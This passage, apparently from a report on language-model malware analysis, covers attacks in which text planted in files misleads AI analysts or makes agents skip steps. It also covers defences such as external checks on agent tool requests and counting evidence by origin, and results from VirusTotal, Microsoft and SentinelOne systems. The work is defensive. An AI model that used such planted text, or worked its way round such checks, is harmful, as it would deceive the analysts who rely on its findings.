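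This would probably expose the ALIBI story, because an attacker can copy a company's name into a file but cannot sign the file as that company without its private key. Choi and colleagues did not test the proposal. A missing signature is weak evidence of harm, because much legitimate software is unsigned, including some of the open-source tools in the MARS collection. An attacker could also change the story and present the file as one of those unsigned tools. A valid signature is stronger evidence, but it identifies only the signer, and attackers sometimes steal signing keys.

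Agents need a further check because they can act on what they read even when the prompt labels it as data. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires the model to submit each action as a structured request that names the tool, its inputs and the reason for using it. A fixed program outside the model checks that the tool is on an approved list, the inputs are valid, the analyst has given permission and the action stays within resource limits. It refuses any request for unrestricted command-line access or for access to a network address or program path chosen by the attacker.

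In the RARE-Bench experiment with labelled text, this check refused all 15 unsafe proposals and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst. The check worked as designed on these requests, but the agent met the standard for task success in only 8 of the 40 cases with an approved request.

Checking each action an agent requests also cannot prevent it from skipping necessary steps. If planted text causes a model to skip the network analysis, there is no request to refuse. An operator would have to run important steps regardless of what the model proposes.

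A third check is to have software outside the model count evidence by its origin. This stopped all 32 falsely corroborated claims in the experiment described above. In an earlier experiment on 20 other programs, it reduced accepted false claims from 23 of 40 to none and kept all 40 true claims. The benefit disappeared when Santos-Grueiro replaced the record of origins with one that treated every item as separate, which confirms that the benefit came from tracing the origins.

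The software can count evidence by origin only if the system keeps each item's history from the moment a tool extracts it. Once a summary merges the items into ordinary text, a later stage cannot reliably work out which came from the same place. Counting by origin also corrects only one kind of mistake. In the earlier experiment, a broader measure counted a case as successful only if the model completed the task and the system made the right decision about the evidence. Counting by origin raised the number of successes from 130 to 153 out of 320 cases, so more than half still failed.

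### Systems in use

VirusTotal, Microsoft and SentinelOne have described their systems in some detail. None of these accounts includes a test against an attacker who adapts to the system, so their figures measure accuracy on ordinary files.

VirusTotal's Code Insight gives a second opinion alongside conventional antivirus products. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes how it analyses programs for Apple devices. Full decompiled code would be too long and too slow to process, so the system sends Gemini a single request containing only the program's imports, exports, important strings, entry points and summaries of some functions. On 18 October 2025, VirusTotal ran it on all 9,981 Apple programs it received for the first time that day. Gemini received no antivirus results, so other products' verdicts could not influence its own.

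Code Insight flagged 164 programs, while at least one of more than 70 antivirus products flagged 67. Of those 67, 30 were false alarms from Microsoft's product, which Microsoft later corrected. Another three were cracked software that the ClamAV scanner flags by policy, although Code Insight found no malicious behaviour in them. Alerting whenever any antivirus product flagged a program would therefore have produced false or disputed alarms for about half of the 67.

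Quintero and colleagues write that Code Insight found nearly 100 programs that the antivirus products had missed, but their other figures imply a higher number. If Code Insight cleared 33 of the 67 programs that the antivirus products flagged, both can have flagged at most 34, which leaves at least 130 that only Code Insight flagged. Many of these were adware, software licence-key generators or game cheats, which are not clearly malware. At least one was harmless, a component of the Hopper decompiler that Code Insight described correctly but judged malicious.

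Some of the 164 programs that Code Insight flagged were malware that antivirus products had missed. One downloaded a second script from the attacker's server, ran it and sent stolen data back. No antivirus product detected it on the first day, but 11 did by 28 October. Another pretended to unlock paid features in Adobe Lightroom and showed a fake login window to steal passwords. No product had detected it by 3 November. These cases show that a language model can add detections to a conventional system. Detection and false-positive rates can't be calculated from them, because Quintero and colleagues do not report the true labels of all 9,981 programs, or even of all 164 that were flagged.

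Microsoft's Project Ire is an agent that does more of a human reverse engineer's work. It first identifies the file's type and maps the order in which the file's functions can run. A language model then examines the functions one by one, calling decompilers, sandboxes and other tools, and adds each finding to a log. A separate validator checks the claims in the final report against this log and statements from human experts. In one case, Ire misidentified a function as a defence against debugging, and the validator marked the claim as unsupported.

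Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, from August 2025, gives results for two sets of files:

| Files tested | Malware detected | Harmless files flagged | Flagged files that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | 83% | 2% | 98% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that other automated systems could not classify | 26% | 4% | 89% |

The files in the second row are more like those that would reach the last stage of a cascade. Ire found only about a quarter of the malware among them, probably in part because files that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for others. This is a reason to doubt calculations that assume detectors fail independently. But the two sets also differ in other ways, since the first contains only drivers and the second only files created after the language models' training ended.

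Still, finding a quarter of this malware is useful, because all of these files would otherwise have waited for a person to review them. The three rates imply that slightly more than half of the files were malicious, so Ire found roughly 580 malicious files and raised about 70 false alarms. The 89% would not hold for ordinary traffic. If only 1% of the files were malicious and the other two rates stayed the same, about 6% of Ire's alerts would be correct. According to Microsoft's undated project page, *Project Ire*, the system will become part of Defender as Binary Analyzer.

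SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, built a system in which four agents check one another's analysis of Mac malware (*Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine*). The agents run in sequence, each with the output of a different reverse-engineering tool. Each agent receives the earlier findings and must accept or reject them, giving a reason for every rejection. In a second round, the agents review the disputed claims in a different order, and a fifth agent writes the report. All five agents use Claude models.

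The system caught several errors made by the tools. In one malicious program, the first tool changed a slash in a web address to an underscore, and the agent using Ghidra corrected it. In another, a decompiler error suggested that the malware had a "download" command, and the agents rejected that claim. They also confirmed hidden text that only Ghidra had found at first. SentinelOne reports these examples but no detection or false-positive rate.

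This kind of review should work better against tool errors than against deliberate deception. If one decompiler outputs a command that isn't in the file, the other three tools can show that it is missing. If the attacker has written a false explanation into the file, all four tools will correctly report that the text is there. The agents might still reject the explanation, but they use closely related models and receive one another's conclusions, so their judgements are not independent.

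SentinelOne's method of collecting evidence may offer more protection. Fixed scripts extract all the strings, imports and function details before the agent starts, so planted text cannot make an agent skip that step. The developers estimate that letting each agent decide what to request from its tool would take 15 to 50 requests for a typical analysis of one function. At first, the scripts printed "Analysis complete" even when a tool failed, and the agent drew meaningless findings from an empty file. The developers changed the scripts to stop and report the failure.
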